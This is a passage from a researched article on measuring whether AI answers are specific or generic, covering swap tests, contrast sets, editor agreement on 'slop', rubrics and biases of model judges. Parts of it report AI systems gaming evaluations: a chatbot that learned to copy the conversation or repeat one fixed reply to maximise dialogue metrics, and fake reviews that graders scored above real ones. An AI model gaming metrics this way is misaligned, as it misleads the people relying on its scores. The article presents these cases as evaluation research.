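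Researchers who tried the system on their own papers were also less impressed than one would expect from the swap results. Of the 308 who responded, 31% thought the feedback was at least about as specific as peer reviewers' feedback, and another 33% thought it was less specific than many reviewers' but more specific than some. More than a third did not rate it that highly. One complained that the reasons were "too vague and not domain specific".

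*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) has figures for 75,800 reviews from ICLR 2026. It reports that the average embedding similarity between reviews of different papers was 0.486 when AI had written both in full and 0.467 for the other reviews. That gap is small, and a shared format could account for some of it. A swap test would also need to measure how well each review matched its own paper, which the figures don't include.

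### Asking a model judge which texts belong together

An evaluator can also leave the matching to a model judge. Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, showed a judge two responses at a time and asked whether they came from the same source, such as the same article to summarise. Some pairs did, and the others were shuffled. They scored the results as

$$\text{TPR} + \text{TNR} - 1$$

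where TPR is the share of real pairs that the judge recognises and TNR is the share of shuffled pairs that it rejects. A judge that recognises 80% of real pairs and rejects 90% of shuffled ones gives a score of 0.7. If the responses are so generic that the judge can only guess, the score is about 0. Always answering "same source" also gives 0, since the judge then recognises every real pair but rejects no shuffled ones.

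The researchers prompted GPT-4o-mini to play about 30 kinds of writer, some faithful to the source and others lazy or deceptive, in each of ten tasks, which included translating, summarising and reviewing papers. With the same-source question, GPT-4o-mini's scores separated good writers from bad ones by more than half a standard deviation in all ten tasks. When the researchers asked it which of two responses was better, without showing it the source, its choices separated them by that much in only four tasks. For paper reviews, those choices favoured the bad writers.

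The method was much weaker at assessing individual reviews. A pair of faithful reviews outscored a pair with one bad review only 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Robertson and Koyejo attribute this to compression, since the papers were about 20 times as long as the reviews. Two careful reviewers can pick different faults from a long paper, and a judge may then rate it less likely that they read the same one.

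### Picking one image out of 5,000

To measure specificity, an evaluator needs a contrast set, a list of the alternatives that an answer could rule out. This is easy with pictures, because a program can check which pictures in a collection fit a description. "A small red chair" fits fewer of them than "a red chair", so it is more specific.

Kapur, Hawkins and Kreiss (2026), in *When More Words Say Less*, used 5,000 photographs with captions written by people. For each caption, a program called CLIPScore rated the match with its own photograph and with the other 4,999. If $s(d,i)$ is the match between description $d$ and its own image $i$, the rank of that image is

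$$1 + \sum_{i'\neq i}\mathbf{1}\big[s(d,i') > s(d,i)\big]$$

A rank of 1 means no other photograph fits the caption better. If the caption is vague, hundreds of photographs could rank ahead of the right one.

GPT-4o-mini rewrote each caption in two ways. The first made the caption longer without adding information. For example, it padded "There are three girls playing a video game together" by giving the number of girls as "a total of three" and describing their game as an activity. The second added details, such as the Nintendo Wii and its steering wheels, from four other people's captions of the same photograph. GPT-4o-mini also described each photograph directly.

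| Description | Mean rank of the right photograph |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini's own | 7.9 |
| Human caption with added detail | 12.2 |
| Original human caption | 26.8 |
| Human caption with padding | 34.2 |

Padding should have left the rank unchanged, because the padded caption is true of exactly the same photographs. Kapur and colleagues suspect that the model behind CLIPScore was trained on the original captions, which would give those captions an advantage. Any such advantage doesn't affect the comparison between added detail and padding, because GPT-4o-mini rewrote both kinds of caption.

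People also clearly preferred added detail to padding of about the same length. Thirty participants each saw 30 photographs, each with two descriptions, and chose the description they would want if they couldn't see the picture. However, they had been instructed to take into account that a long description can contain less information than a short one. The result therefore shows that people can recognise padding when they are looking for it, but not that they would object to it unprompted.

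A made-up detail might also make a description more distinctive and so improve its rank. To test this, the researchers took 37 accurate captions and had GPT-4o-mini make three versions of each, with one detail changed so that it no longer fitted the photograph. The false details worsened the mean rank from 17.05 to 30.91. The altered captions still ranked slightly better than the average padded but accurate caption, though this comparison is rough because the 37 captions were a small selection.

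Invented details are harder to detect in text answers than in image captions. CLIPScore could compare each false detail with the photograph, but nothing in the baker's question conflicts with the invented study in answer D.

Kapur and colleagues also tried different ways of getting shorter descriptions. Telling GPT-4o-mini to be as concise as possible shortened its descriptions but still improved their mean rank by about two places. Limiting it to 200 characters gave ranks about ten places worse than asking for concision did. The researchers suggest that a model may cut details arbitrarily to meet a strict limit, but can keep the most distinctive ones when told to be concise. However, the request for concision also left the model more room, and in both of the paper's examples it produced a description about twice as long as the one with the character limit. The researchers say that the difference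 holds at matched lengths, but that depends on a statistical adjustment.

The baker's answers need a different contrast set, such as 12 plans to proof the dough for one hour, two hours and so on up to 12. Answer A's "Keep an eye on your timing" rules out none of them, E's "shorten the proof" rules out the four plans of nine hours or more, and B's "try four hours" rules out 11. Unlike the method for comparing "Ontario" with "Canada", this ranking doesn't require one piece of advice to imply another. The fingertip dent may be the most useful part of B, but it rules out no plans because it doesn't specify a time. It would count only if the set contained doughs at different stages of proofing.

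### Answers that repeat the question

The easiest way to match a question is to repeat it. "Yes, nine hours at 27 °C does sound like the trouble with your sourdough" gives no advice, but five of its nine content words are in the baker's question. Its match is 5/12, or 0.42, and its swap score against the same three questions is 0.38, more than twice B's.

Automatic measures of conversation have had this weakness for years. In *Probing the Robustness of Trained Metrics for Conversational Dialogue Systems*, Deriu, Tuggener and colleagues (2022) trained a chatbot to get the highest possible scores from six such measures on three sets of conversations. In three of the 18 combinations of measure and conversation set, it learned to repeat what the other speaker had just written. When the researchers copied the conversation into the reply, the copied text scored higher than the human replies in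 12 of the 18 combinations. One measure gave copied text 0.81 and human replies 0.41.

More often, in 13 of the 18 combinations, the chatbot learned to give the same reply every time. In one set of everyday conversations, it told everyone that it hoped things would work out and asked what kind of car they had bought. That reply scored 0.985 on a measure where human replies scored 0.898. A swap test would catch it, because a fixed reply matches other conversations as well as it matches the current one. Text copied from the conversation would still pass, because it matches only that conversation.

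To remove the credit for repetition, an evaluator can measure what an answer adds to the question. Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard*, do this for reviews of research papers with a measure called GEM-S:

$$\log P(y\mid x,z) - \log P(y\mid z)$$

Here $x$ is the review being scored, $y$ is another person's review of the same paper, and $z$ is the paper's abstract. A model first summarises both reviews in a standard style, so that similar phrasing earns no credit. A language model then estimates how probable $y$ is given both $x$ and $z$, and again given only $z$. The score is high if $x$ helps to predict $y$. A review that only restates the abstract adds nothing to $z$, so it scores about 0.

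In the baker example, $z$ would be the question and $y$ might be an experienced baker's reply. The answer that repeats the question wouldn't help predict that reply, but B would make "overproofed" and a shorter time more likely.

Xu and colleagues tested GEM-S on 300 papers by replacing a genuine review with one that Claude 3 Sonnet had written from the abstract alone. The fake reviews scored 0.72 standard deviations higher than the real ones when GPT-4o graded them directly, but 0.57 lower under GEM-S. Without the abstract in the formula, the drop was only 0.19, so most of the benefit came from discounting what the abstract already said.

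GEM-S is harder to manipulate than a direct grade, but it wasn't more accurate on honest work. On students' comments about one another's project proposals, its scores correlated at 0.48 with an instructor's grades, while GPT-4o's direct grades correlated at 0.54. GEM-S also needs comparison reviews written by people, because if GPT-4o wrote them all, the measure could unfairly favour GPT-4o.

### Choosing the other questions

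The verdict on an answer can depend on which questions the evaluator swaps in. A scores 0.04 when the only alternatives are the questions about sponge cake and pie crust, because neither contains the word "sourdough", but −0.02 when the only alternative is the question about a dense sourdough loaf. B scores well above zero in both cases.

Random alternatives therefore make the test too easy, because an answer can pass merely by being on the right topic. *Improving Dialog Evaluation with a Multi-reference Adversarial Dataset and Large Scale Pretraining* (2020) found a similar problem with trained measures of conversation. These measures were very good at telling relevant replies from random ones, but they accepted many irrelevant replies that people had written specifically to fool them.

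A stricter method is to change one detail of the question that should change the answer. Suppose another baker writes, "My sourdough collapses after proofing for two hours at 18 °C. What should I change?" Two hours in a cool kitchen is very unlikely to be too long, so B would be wrong for this baker, while A would be exactly as suitable as before. The word-overlap scores fit this result. A matches both questions equally and gets 0, while B gets 0.12.

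The alternative questions can also be too similar to the original. If the other baker had proofed the dough for ten hours at 28 °C, B would be good advice for both bakers but would wrongly fail the swap test. The evaluator needs to know enough about the topic to choose questions that need different answers.

Researchers who study personalised models face the same choice when they swap users instead of questions. *Less Is Personal* (2026) gives a model selected records of a user's past behaviour, then tests whether it matters whose records they are. The loosest swap replaces the whole profile with another user's, while the strictest replaces a record with one from another user that is similar in content and equally relevant to the request. If the results get worse even with the strictest swap, the model was probably using something personal, and not just benefiting from a good example of the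 task. Some records have no close counterpart, so the strictest test covers only the ones that do.

The number of alternatives matters less than their type, at least for comparing large groups of answers. Kapur and colleagues repeated their ranking with contrast sets of different sizes, and the four kinds of description came out in the same order every time. The mean ranks for added detail and padding were almost identical with three alternatives (1.007 and 1.020) and further apart with 100 (1.22 and 1.67).

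The ranking of a single description depends more on which photographs are in the collection. In the researchers' example, if their photographs included few green walls, "a bathroom with a green wall" could rank as more specific than "a bathroom with two toilet seats", even though bathrooms with two toilets are surely rarer in the real world. The researchers therefore recommend the method for comparing sets of descriptions, not for grading individual ones.

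### Tailored answers that do not help

The swap test measures whether an answer fits its question, not whether it is useful. On the AskReddit questions, model judges gave the real answers an average of 4.1 to 4.6 out of 5 for relevance, depending on the judge, and the swapped answers 1.2. But the same judges hardly distinguished between the five models, whose cosine similarity scores were also close, all between 28.6% and 29.2%. The models may have been about equally good, but Krishnappa and colleagues had no human ratings to check this. They acknowledge that a large gap between real and swapped answers doesn't show that a measure tracks quality.

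*UXBench Pro* (2026) shows that an answer can be tailored to its user and still not be preferred. It compares answers that a model wrote with and without a profile of the user. A model judge that couldn't see the profile preferred the answer written without it 62.5% of the time. When the judge could see the profile, this fell by 7.7 points to 54.8%, so it still preferred the untailored answer slightly more often. Showing the judge a scrambled profile instead removed 57% of the drop, so about 4.4 points came from the match between the answer and the user. The other 3.3 points seem to have come from showing the judge a profile of any kind.

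Readers can also get more specific advice than they want. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a trial in which an AI system reviewed submissions to AAAI-26, a large AI conference. Respondents liked that it was thorough and turned criticisms into suggestions for revision. But they complained that the reviews were too long and full of nitpicking, which made more work for authors and other reviewers.

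A contrast set can't show which details matter. Kapur and colleagues point out that a house with a red roof in the background may distinguish a photograph better than the person with a hat in the foreground. Someone who can't see the picture would probably rather hear about the person.

The swap test also does not penalise answer D for its invented study. Under the word version, D scores 0.16 against the same three questions and B scores 0.17. This small difference arises because the extra sentence adds length, not because it is false.

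## How well people and model judges recognise generic text

The swap test depends on a good choice of other questions. Asking a person or a model judge whether an answer is generic is simpler, but it works only if different judges give similar verdicts. In one detailed study of slop, professional editors agreed barely more often than chance.

### What experts mean by slop

Shaib and colleagues asked 19 experts, most of whom worked in language processing, machine learning or writing, to define "slop" and list its signs. They sorted the replies into seven codes under three themes. Eight of the experts had never heard the word used for AI output.

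| Theme | Code | Faults it covers | Experts who mentioned it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information utility | Density | Many words with little content; statements that would fit almost any context | 5 |
| Information utility | Relevance | Content that doesn't address the question or task | 9 |
| Information quality | Factuality | False, invented or misleading claims | 7 |
| Information quality | Bias | A one-sided view, or no point of view where the text needs one | 2 |
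| Style quality | Structure | Repetition; formulaic patterns | 7; 2 |
| Style quality | Coherence | Poor organisation | 6 |
| Style quality | Tone | Unnatural, wordy, needlessly complex or unsuitable language | 1 to 5, depending on the fault |

Generic answers mostly fall under the density and relevance labels. The guide for editors gives the example of someone who asks how to improve their marathon time and gets a list of the health benefits of running. Answer A would probably get both labels, while answer D would get the one for factuality. A reader who is told only that a text is "slop" therefore can't tell whether it is generic, false or just badly written.

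### How far editors agreed

Three copy-editors, each with at least 15 years' experience, applied the codes to news articles and to short answers to search queries. The articles included human originals, versions by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and o1-pro, and versions by the same models that were meant to avoid the usual signs of AI writing. For each text, an editor first decided whether it was slop, then highlighted the faulty passages and gave each one a code. All three editors read the same 55 texts so that the researchers could compare their judgements.

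On the yes-or-no verdict, Cohen's kappa for the three pairs of editors was −0.12, 0.01 and 0.11. A negative kappa means less agreement than chance would produce. Shaib and colleagues caution that kappa can look poor when a label is uncommon, and the editors called only 36% of the texts slop. They therefore also report Gwet's AC1, which has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. For a yes-or-no label,

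$$AC_1 = \frac{p_o - 2\pi(1-\pi)}{1 - 2\pi(1-\pi)}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $\pi$ is the share of texts labelled "yes", averaged over the two readers. The three pairs scored 0.07, 0.16 and 0.21, which is still poor. Those figures imply that two editors gave the same verdict on only about 50–60% of the texts. They did somewhat better on the news articles alone, where the AC1 reached 0.42 for one pair.

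The editors seem to have agreed much better on some codes. Agreement (AC1) was 0.75 for factuality, 0.73 for bias, 0.55 for density and 0.51 for coherence. Shaib and colleagues treat anything above 0.5 as dependable.

But AC1 has the opposite weakness to kappa, because it can be high when two readers agree only that a fault is rare. The two readers from the first section each mark 10% of answers at random, so they agree on 82% of them. Their kappa is 0, but their AC1 is (0.82 − 0.18)/(1 − 0.18), or 0.78.

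The density result has this problem. One pair of editors had an AC1 of 0.94 for density, but the published figures imply that they both marked it in only one of the 55 texts and neither marked it in 51. The third editor marked it in nearly half. The AC1 between that editor and the other two was 0.23 and 0.30, and kappa was below 0.1. The overall AC1 of 0.55 therefore comes largely from agreement between two editors who rarely used the label. The factuality result is better, since the same two editors had a kappa of 0.51, though neither agreed with the third editor beyond chance.

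The highlighting looks more consistent. For each pair of editors, the researchers calculated the share of one editor's highlighted text that the other had also highlighted, regardless of the code each had chosen. The averages were 0.64, 0.67 and 0.80. These figures don't correct for chance, and they count a paragraph that neither editor highlighted as perfect agreement, so the overlap between highlighted passages must be lower.

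The editors disagreed partly because some were stricter than others. The third editor highlighted 12.6 passages per news article, compared with 5.9 and 3.7 for the other two. Differences in strictness are easier to fix than disagreements about what counts as a fault, because an evaluator can ask editors to rank texts from best to worst instead of deciding how bad a text must be to count as slop.

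### Which faults led to a verdict of slop

Editors tended to highlight more passages in texts they judged to be slop, with a correlation of 0.70 for news and 0.51 for the search answers. Part of this link comes from the procedure, because the written guide told editors to highlight passages after answering "yes", although they could also do so after a "no".

Density, relevance, coherence, tone and bias all predicted the verdict for news, while factuality and structure were the strongest predictors for the search answers. The search answers averaged only 55 words, so they had little room for padding, and someone who has asked a question probably minds a wrong answer more than a dull one. Shaib and colleagues report that all seven codes were significant predictors across the whole collection, but one of their tables shows only five.

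The editors also applied different standards. One editor's verdicts depended on density, relevance, factuality and bias. Only density significantly predicted another's, and no code significantly predicted the third's. Averaging their verdicts would hide these differences, so it makes more sense to collect a separate judgment on each fault.

### Automatic measures and model judges

Shaib and colleagues then tried to predict the verdicts with software. Measures of sentence structure, such as how deeply phrases nest and how often verbs are passive, did best, with an AUROC of 0.64 (± 0.06) or 0.68 (± 0.09) depending on the statistical model. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen slop text scores higher than a randomly chosen text that isn't slop, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. For news alone, other measures, such as word predictability and repetition, did better,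 so sentence structure may not be a better clue than other measures in general.

The researchers also gave three language models the editors' guide and asked them for the same yes-or-no verdict. Precision is the share of the texts a model flagged that the editors also judged to be slop, and recall is the share of the texts the editors judged to be slop that the model also flagged.

| Judge | Texts called slop | Precision | Recall | Kappa with editors |
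|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 8% | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3% | 0.25 | 0.08 | −0.01 |
| o3-mini | 7% | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.03 |

The editors called 34% of these texts slop, so flagging texts at random would give a precision of about 0.34. The models' precision was not meaningfully higher. But the editors' kappas with one another were also close to zero, so this test can't show that a model is a worse judge than a fourth editor would be. The models were also far more lenient than the editors.

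GPT-5 was no better at finding the faulty passages. It had a precision of 0.14 and a recall of 0.11. The average editor highlighted roughly 15% of a news article, so picking passages at random would have given about the same precision. Showing GPT-5 examples made little difference. Qwen-7B, a much smaller model, reached a precision of 0.32 and a recall of 0.30 after training on editors' annotations.

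GPT-5 seemed to improve when the researchers asked about one code at a time. It highlighted something in 80% of the articles, compared with 82% for the editors, with a precision of 0.81 and a recall of 0.83. But chance would produce nearly the same figures, because two judges who each flag about 80% of articles at random will usually flag the same ones.

The results for individual codes suggest that GPT-5 had simply become too strict. It found a density fault in every article, while the editors found one in 32%. For relevance, the figures were 91% and 27%. The paper gives GPT-5 an F1 score of 0.90 for detecting whether an article had a density fault. F1 combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

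$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If GPT-5 flagged every article for padding and the editors flagged 32%, its recall was 1 and its precision 0.32, giving an F1 of about 0.48. Depending on how the researchers phrased the question, the model either labelled 8% of texts as slop or flagged padding in all of them.

The number of faults in a text may be a better target for a model than an overall verdict. Shaib and colleagues also tested a reward model for writing quality that other researchers had trained on AI passages and experts' edits of them. On news, its scores correlated at 0.25 with the verdict and 0.48 with the number of highlighted passages.

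### Spotting novel phrases in fiction

Model judges had more success with the passages of fiction that Saakyan and colleagues gave to 26 professional writers. The researchers asked GPT-5, two Claude models and two Gemini models to pick out the phrases that the writers had found novel. After seeing some examples, GPT-5 had an F1 of 41.3 out of 100, compared with 9.6 for a similar number of random phrases of similar length. The models also looked for phrases that didn't make sense in context. GPT-5 scored 13.5 on this task, compared with 2.3 for random phrases. The five models had similar scores, and examples helped them little.

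GPT-5 did much better than chance at both tasks, but its low score for awkward phrases means that it missed most of them, flagged many phrases that the writers had accepted, or both.

Several differences between the studies could explain why the models did so much better here. Saakyan and colleagues asked for particular phrases instead of a verdict on a whole text. A striking phrase is visible on the page, but to notice that an article is padded or misses the point, a judge has to think about what it could have contained instead. The scoring was also more forgiving. A model got credit for matching any of the three writers who had read a passage, and a phrase counted as a match if it contained the writer's phrase or was part of it.

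The writers may not have agreed with one another much better than the editors did. Saakyan and colleagues report a kappa of 0.78 for novelty, which corresponds to 89% raw agreement because the version they used assumes readers would agree half the time by chance. But the writers found only about 7% of phrases novel, so they would have agreed on about 87% by chance, and Cohen's formula would give a kappa of roughly 0.15. A score of 41.3 may be closer to the best possible than it looks, because no judge can agree with all three people when they disagree with one another.

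GPT-5 also counted the novel and awkward phrases in imitations of famous authors. Its count of novel phrases helped predict which imitations experts preferred, but its count of awkward phrases did not. On LMArena, a site where the public votes on pairs of AI answers, more awkward phrases significantly lowered the odds that voters would prefer a text (odds ratio 0.77), while the effect of novel phrases was smaller and only borderline significant. Perhaps GPT-5's labels of awkward phrases match the public's judgment better than professional writers'. But the experts compared human writing with AI writing, while the public compared two AI texts, so the difference in results may not be due to the readers.

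### How to write a specificity rubric

Readers might agree more often if they answered narrower questions than "Is this generic?" A rubric lists those questions and gives the rule for turning the answers into a score.

Learning Commons' *Student Response Specificity* describes an automatic rubric for teachers' feedback on short pieces of student writing, released in June 2026. GPT-5.4 gives the feedback a 1 if it responds to the student's own idea, wording or evidence and shows an accurate understanding of it, and otherwise a 0. The model also reports on three points separately:

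- whether the feedback refers to something specific in the student's work
- whether it avoids stock phrases that could apply to any response
- whether it reflects what the student actually wrote

These points measure tailoring, despite the evaluator's name. The third is especially useful because detailed feedback can still respond to a claim the student never made.

The documentation's own example shows a weakness. A student writes that AI pets are a good alternative to real ones because they could help around the house. The feedback begins, "You're right, the AI pets could help around the house", and then asks for more details from the article. It gets a 1 on all three points, although the only tailored part repeats the student's words and the request for details would suit almost any student. If feedback fails, Learning Commons advises developers to have their model quote or restate part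 of the student's response first. Feedback could then pass by repeating the student's words, just as an answer can pass a swap test by repeating the question.

Learning Commons optimised the evaluator's prompt against expert labels but gives no accuracy figure. Its *Introduction* to the feedback evaluators says it has validated them only on one kind of exercise, in which students complete a sentence with "because", and warns against using them for grading without human review.

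In *Lessons Learned in Assessing Student Reflections with LLMs*, Elaraby and Litman (2025) used a four-level rubric for comments that students wrote after science and engineering classes about what had confused or interested them.

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | The student reports nothing confusing or interesting |
| 2 | The comment concerns organisation, such as homework or exams, and not the course content |
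| 3 | It mentions course content without details |
| 4 | It gives specific details of the course content |

The rubric comes from a decision tree, so a rater can work through the levels in order. It also scores specificity separately from length. A 27-word comment scored 1 because the student wrote only that the class had been easy, while the six-word comment "Finding the right problem to address" scored 4. On average, though, comments that scored 4 were twice as long as those that scored 3.

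For ordered scores like these, researchers often use quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises a disagreement by the square of its size:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}$$

$O_{ij}$ is the share of texts that one rater scored $i$ and the other scored $j$, and $E_{ij}$ is the share expected by chance. Confusing a 1 with a 4 counts nine times as much as confusing a 3 with a 4. The trained college students who rated the comments had a weighted kappa of 0.668. This figure isn't directly comparable with the editors' figures, because weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses, but the students clearly agreed much more than the editors did.

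The boundary between the top two levels is hard to see in the published examples. A comment that a chart of "undirected vs directed" was confusing to read scored 3, but many readers would find it more specific than the six-word comment that scored 4.

Elaraby and Litman compared several automatic raters on 17,509 comments. DistilBERT, a small model they had trained on 6,680 rated comments from other courses, reached a weighted kappa of 0.658, almost the same as the agreement between human raters. The best of three general-purpose models got 0.595 with only the rubric. Adding three rated comments similar to the one being scored raised this to 0.624, while three random ones lowered it to 0.532. Asking the model to reason before scoring did not improve on its best result. These general-purpose models had only about seven or eight billion parameters, so current assistants may well do better.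 The comparison still suggests that rated examples are worth collecting if they resemble the texts to be scored.

The same approach would work for the baker's question. An evaluator who knows about bread could write three steps:

1. Does the answer give any advice? If not, it scores 1.
2. Does it identify overproofing as the cause? If not, it scores 2.
3. Does it state what to change and by how much? If not, it scores 3. If so, it scores 4.

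Answer A gets 2, E gets 3, and B, C and D get 4. The reply that just repeats the baker's question gets 1, although it would probably satisfy all three of Learning Commons' points. The rubric can't distinguish B from D because it has no criterion for whether the study exists.

The drawback is that somebody has to write such a rubric for every question. *Are Task-Specific Human Rubrics Necessary for AI-Generated Feedback* (2026) examines a possible shortcut for science teaching, basing the rubric on a learning progression, which describes how students' understanding of a topic usually develops. Most questions that people ask chatbots have no learning progression, so an evaluator could write rubrics for a small sample of them and use those rubrics to check a more general judge.

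### What happens when the wording changes

Small changes to the prompt that gives a model judge its rubric can change the verdict. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, researchers asked five models whether replies in conversations were specific, using five wordings of the question. They treated the wordings as five raters and computed Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters.

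| Judge | Agreement between the five wordings |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.55 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.50 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 0.36 |
| Qwen3-VL | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.23 |

The average kappa for specificity was 0.39. When the researchers repeated an identical prompt five times, with the models' randomness set almost to zero, the kappa was 0.89. Specificity did no worse than the other qualities of conversation they tested, with averages of 0.39 for whether a reply was interesting and 0.31 for whether it was understandable. Averages were higher for questions with a firmer basis, at 0.47 for whether an answer was correct and 0.69 for whether the supplied evidence supported it.

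The five wordings differ slightly in meaning. One is "Is the response specific to the context?" Another uses the phrase "specific and tailored", and the other three contrast specific replies with generic ones. A careful judge could accept a reply under the first wording and reject it under the second. People who compared the prompts in the study rated their equivalence at 76 out of 100, which leaves room for differences in meaning.

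But the same sort of rewording affected people much less. Ten annotators using the reworded instructions had an average Fleiss' kappa of 0.80 across several tasks. The paper gives no separate human figure for specificity, which may be harder to agree on than most of the others, as it was for the workers who rated Meena's replies.

Randomness in the model can matter as much as the wording. A setting called temperature controls how freely a model chooses less likely words. When the researchers raised it from almost 0 to 0.7 without changing the wording, agreement between repeated runs fell from 0.89 to 0.39. Learning Commons runs its evaluator at a temperature of 1, so a borderline piece of feedback could score 1 on one run and 0 on the next.

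An evaluator can ask a model judge the same question in several ways and keep the verdict that more than half of the prompts support. On three sets of answers that people had also scored, these majority verdicts correlated with the human scores at 0.55 to 0.63, compared with 0.54 to 0.55 for a simple average of the five prompts used. But when judges gave a score instead of a yes or no, about 41% of cases had no majority verdict. When the researchers filled those gaps with the average score, the method beat simple averaging on only one of the three sets. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from setting aside the difficult cases, which an evaluator could send to a person.

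For yes-or-no questions, the paper recommends using a single prompt, because the original wording gave the same answer as the majority in 94.7% of cases. That is reasonable for a large batch of answers but riskier if generic answers are rare, since the original wording could match the majority nearly every time and still miss most of the generic answers.

Rewording the prompt does less harm when the aim is to compare models. In three tests that ranked four models on conversation quality, it changed at most 10% of the rank positions. The figure was 40% for summaries and 43% for factual answers, and in both cases the top-ranked model sometimes changed.

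It isn't clear how much steadier the newest judges are. When GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 scored the same 400 examples, they agreed fairly well on conversations, with a kappa of 0.68. The researchers take this as a sign that the problem persists in newer models, but two models can agree under each wording and still both change their verdicts when the wording changes. Anyone who plans to rely on a newer judge can test it by running a few hundred answers through several versions of the prompt and having people label those whose verdicts change.

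## Why judges reward vague answers and invented detail

Asking a model judge the same question in several ways can average out some of its inconsistency, but not an error it makes under every wording. Preference models (reward models and model judges) can make two such errors about specificity. They may favour a vague answer because it touches on many topics, which would put answer A above B. They may also credit details they haven't checked, which would put D above B.

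### Rewriting answers to make them vague

A vague answer and a precise one usually differ in other ways too, such as grammar and tone. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tried to hold these constant by comparing two versions of the same answer. GPT-4o answered a question, rewrote its answer to make it vaguer, then rewrote the vague version to make it precise again. The researchers compared the two rewrites and left out the original, so any change GPT-4o makes whenever it rewrites a text should appear in both versions.

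Let $v_i$ be the vague answer in pair $i$, $b_i$ the precise one and $s$ a reward model's score. Let $h_i$ be 1 if most people preferred the vague answer and 0 otherwise. Over $N$ pairs,

$$\text{skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[s(v_i) > s(b_i)\big]$$

$$\text{miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big|\,\mathbf{1}\big[s(v_i) > s(b_i)\big] - h_i\,\Big|$$

Skew is how often the model picks the vague answer, and miscalibration is how often its choice differs from people's. Here is an invented example with five pairs.

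| Pair | Model prefers | People prefer | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | vague | precise | yes |
| 2 | vague | precise | yes |
| 3 | vague | vague | no |
| 4 | precise | precise | no |
| 5 | precise | precise | no |

The model's skew is 3/5, or 60%, and its miscalibration is 2/5, or 40%. People's skew is 20%. A model can match that skew and still make different choices from people. If it chose the vague answer only in pair 1, its skew would be 20% but its miscalibration would still be 40%.

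The researchers tested four open reward models trained on the same preference data and three model judges: GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The 100 questions in the vagueness test were about research on language processing. People wrote 78 of them, and the researchers generated the other 22.

On average, the reward models preferred the vague answer about 61% of the time and disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs, which is no better than chance. The model judges also differed from people more on vagueness and length than on the other features tested (lists, jargon and flattery).

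To correct the reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues took existing pairs in which neither answer was vague and had GPT-4o make the rejected answer vague. They trained the reward models to keep rejecting it. Training on 1,000 of these pairs reduced miscalibration on vagueness by 22.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 9 to 36) and hardly changed scores on a general test of reward models.

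The drop is large, but GPT-4o wrote the vague answers for both training and testing, following the same instructions. The reward models may have learned to recognise GPT-4o's way of being vague. Vague answers written by people or other models would be a better test.

### What else changed in the rewrites

GPT-4o was instructed to write the vague version as an overview that covered "a wider range of related aspects" without much detail. For the precise version, it was instructed to pick the most relevant aspect and explain it in depth, at about the same length. The vague answers were therefore broader as well as less detailed, and a judge might have preferred them for their breadth.

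In the paper's example, someone asks how researchers have studied generating clarification questions. The precise answer names particular models, such as BERT, while the vague one covers eight labelled topics, from data to future directions. A question about a whole field arguably calls for some breadth. The labels may also have helped the vague answer, because in a separate test the judge models preferred the more structured version of an answer 89.5% of the time.

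An experiment could separate breadth from vagueness by using four kinds of answer, as in these examples for the baker.

| | Proofing only | Several topics |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | "Your timing may be off." | Answer A |
| Specific | Answer B | B, plus exact advice on flour and starter |

A judge that rewards vagueness would rank "Your timing may be off" above B, and one that rewards breadth would rank the answer at the bottom right above both A and B.

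The rewrites for length have a similar problem. The researchers told GPT-4o to make an answer longer and change nothing else, but their sample "verbose" answer about exercise adds jogging, cycling, a minimum of 30 minutes a day and the hormone cortisol. A judge could reasonably prefer it for those details. Kapur and colleagues avoided this problem in their study of image descriptions by testing padding and added detail separately.

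The human judgments also vary in quality. Paid participants judged the other four features, but three of the paper's authors judged vagueness, because the questions required expertise. They understood the subject but also knew what the study was about. The paper reports an agreement rate of 85.7%, counting a unanimous verdict as 1 and a two-to-one verdict as 2/3. This implies they were unanimous on about 57% of the pairs, compared with 25% if each had answered at random. For length, the rate of 71.9% implies that participants were unanimous on only about 16%, which is no better than chance, so a model's miscalibration on length means little.

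The experiment shows that these reward models often failed to choose the answer that experts preferred, but it doesn't show that vagueness itself caused those choices. The distinction matters more for fixing a reward model than for choosing one, because penalising vagueness won't help if the model is rewarding breadth.

### Credit for unchecked details

In *OffsetBias*, Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024) looked for patterns in the mistakes of several model judges. One pattern was concreteness bias, in which a judge trusts an answer more because it contains citations, figures or complex terms. To test for it, they collected or wrote 14 pairs of answers in which the worse answer looked more concrete, and showed each pair in both orders.

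GPT-4o chose the better answer 92.9% of the time, GPT-3.5 60.7% and PandaLM, a model trained as a judge, 14.3%. Guessing would give 50%. PandaLM scored only 18.1% over all six biases in the study, so it also did badly on biases other than concreteness. The test had so few pairs that one more wrong choice would lower a judge's score by seven points, and all these models are now old.

In one case, training on ordinary preference data removed most of the problem. Llama 3 8B's score rose from 53.6% to 92.9% after training on about 268,000 existing preference judgments. Adding 8,504 counterexamples raised it to 100%. Many of the counterexamples were fluent answers with a deliberate error. An example in the instructions for making them described the kookaburra, an Australian bird, as native to Korea.

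Park and colleagues warn that such counterexamples can create a bias in the opposite direction. When assessing specificity, a judge may mark B down for "four hours" and "27 °C" if it has learned to penalise figures, or favour D if it has learned to penalise vagueness.

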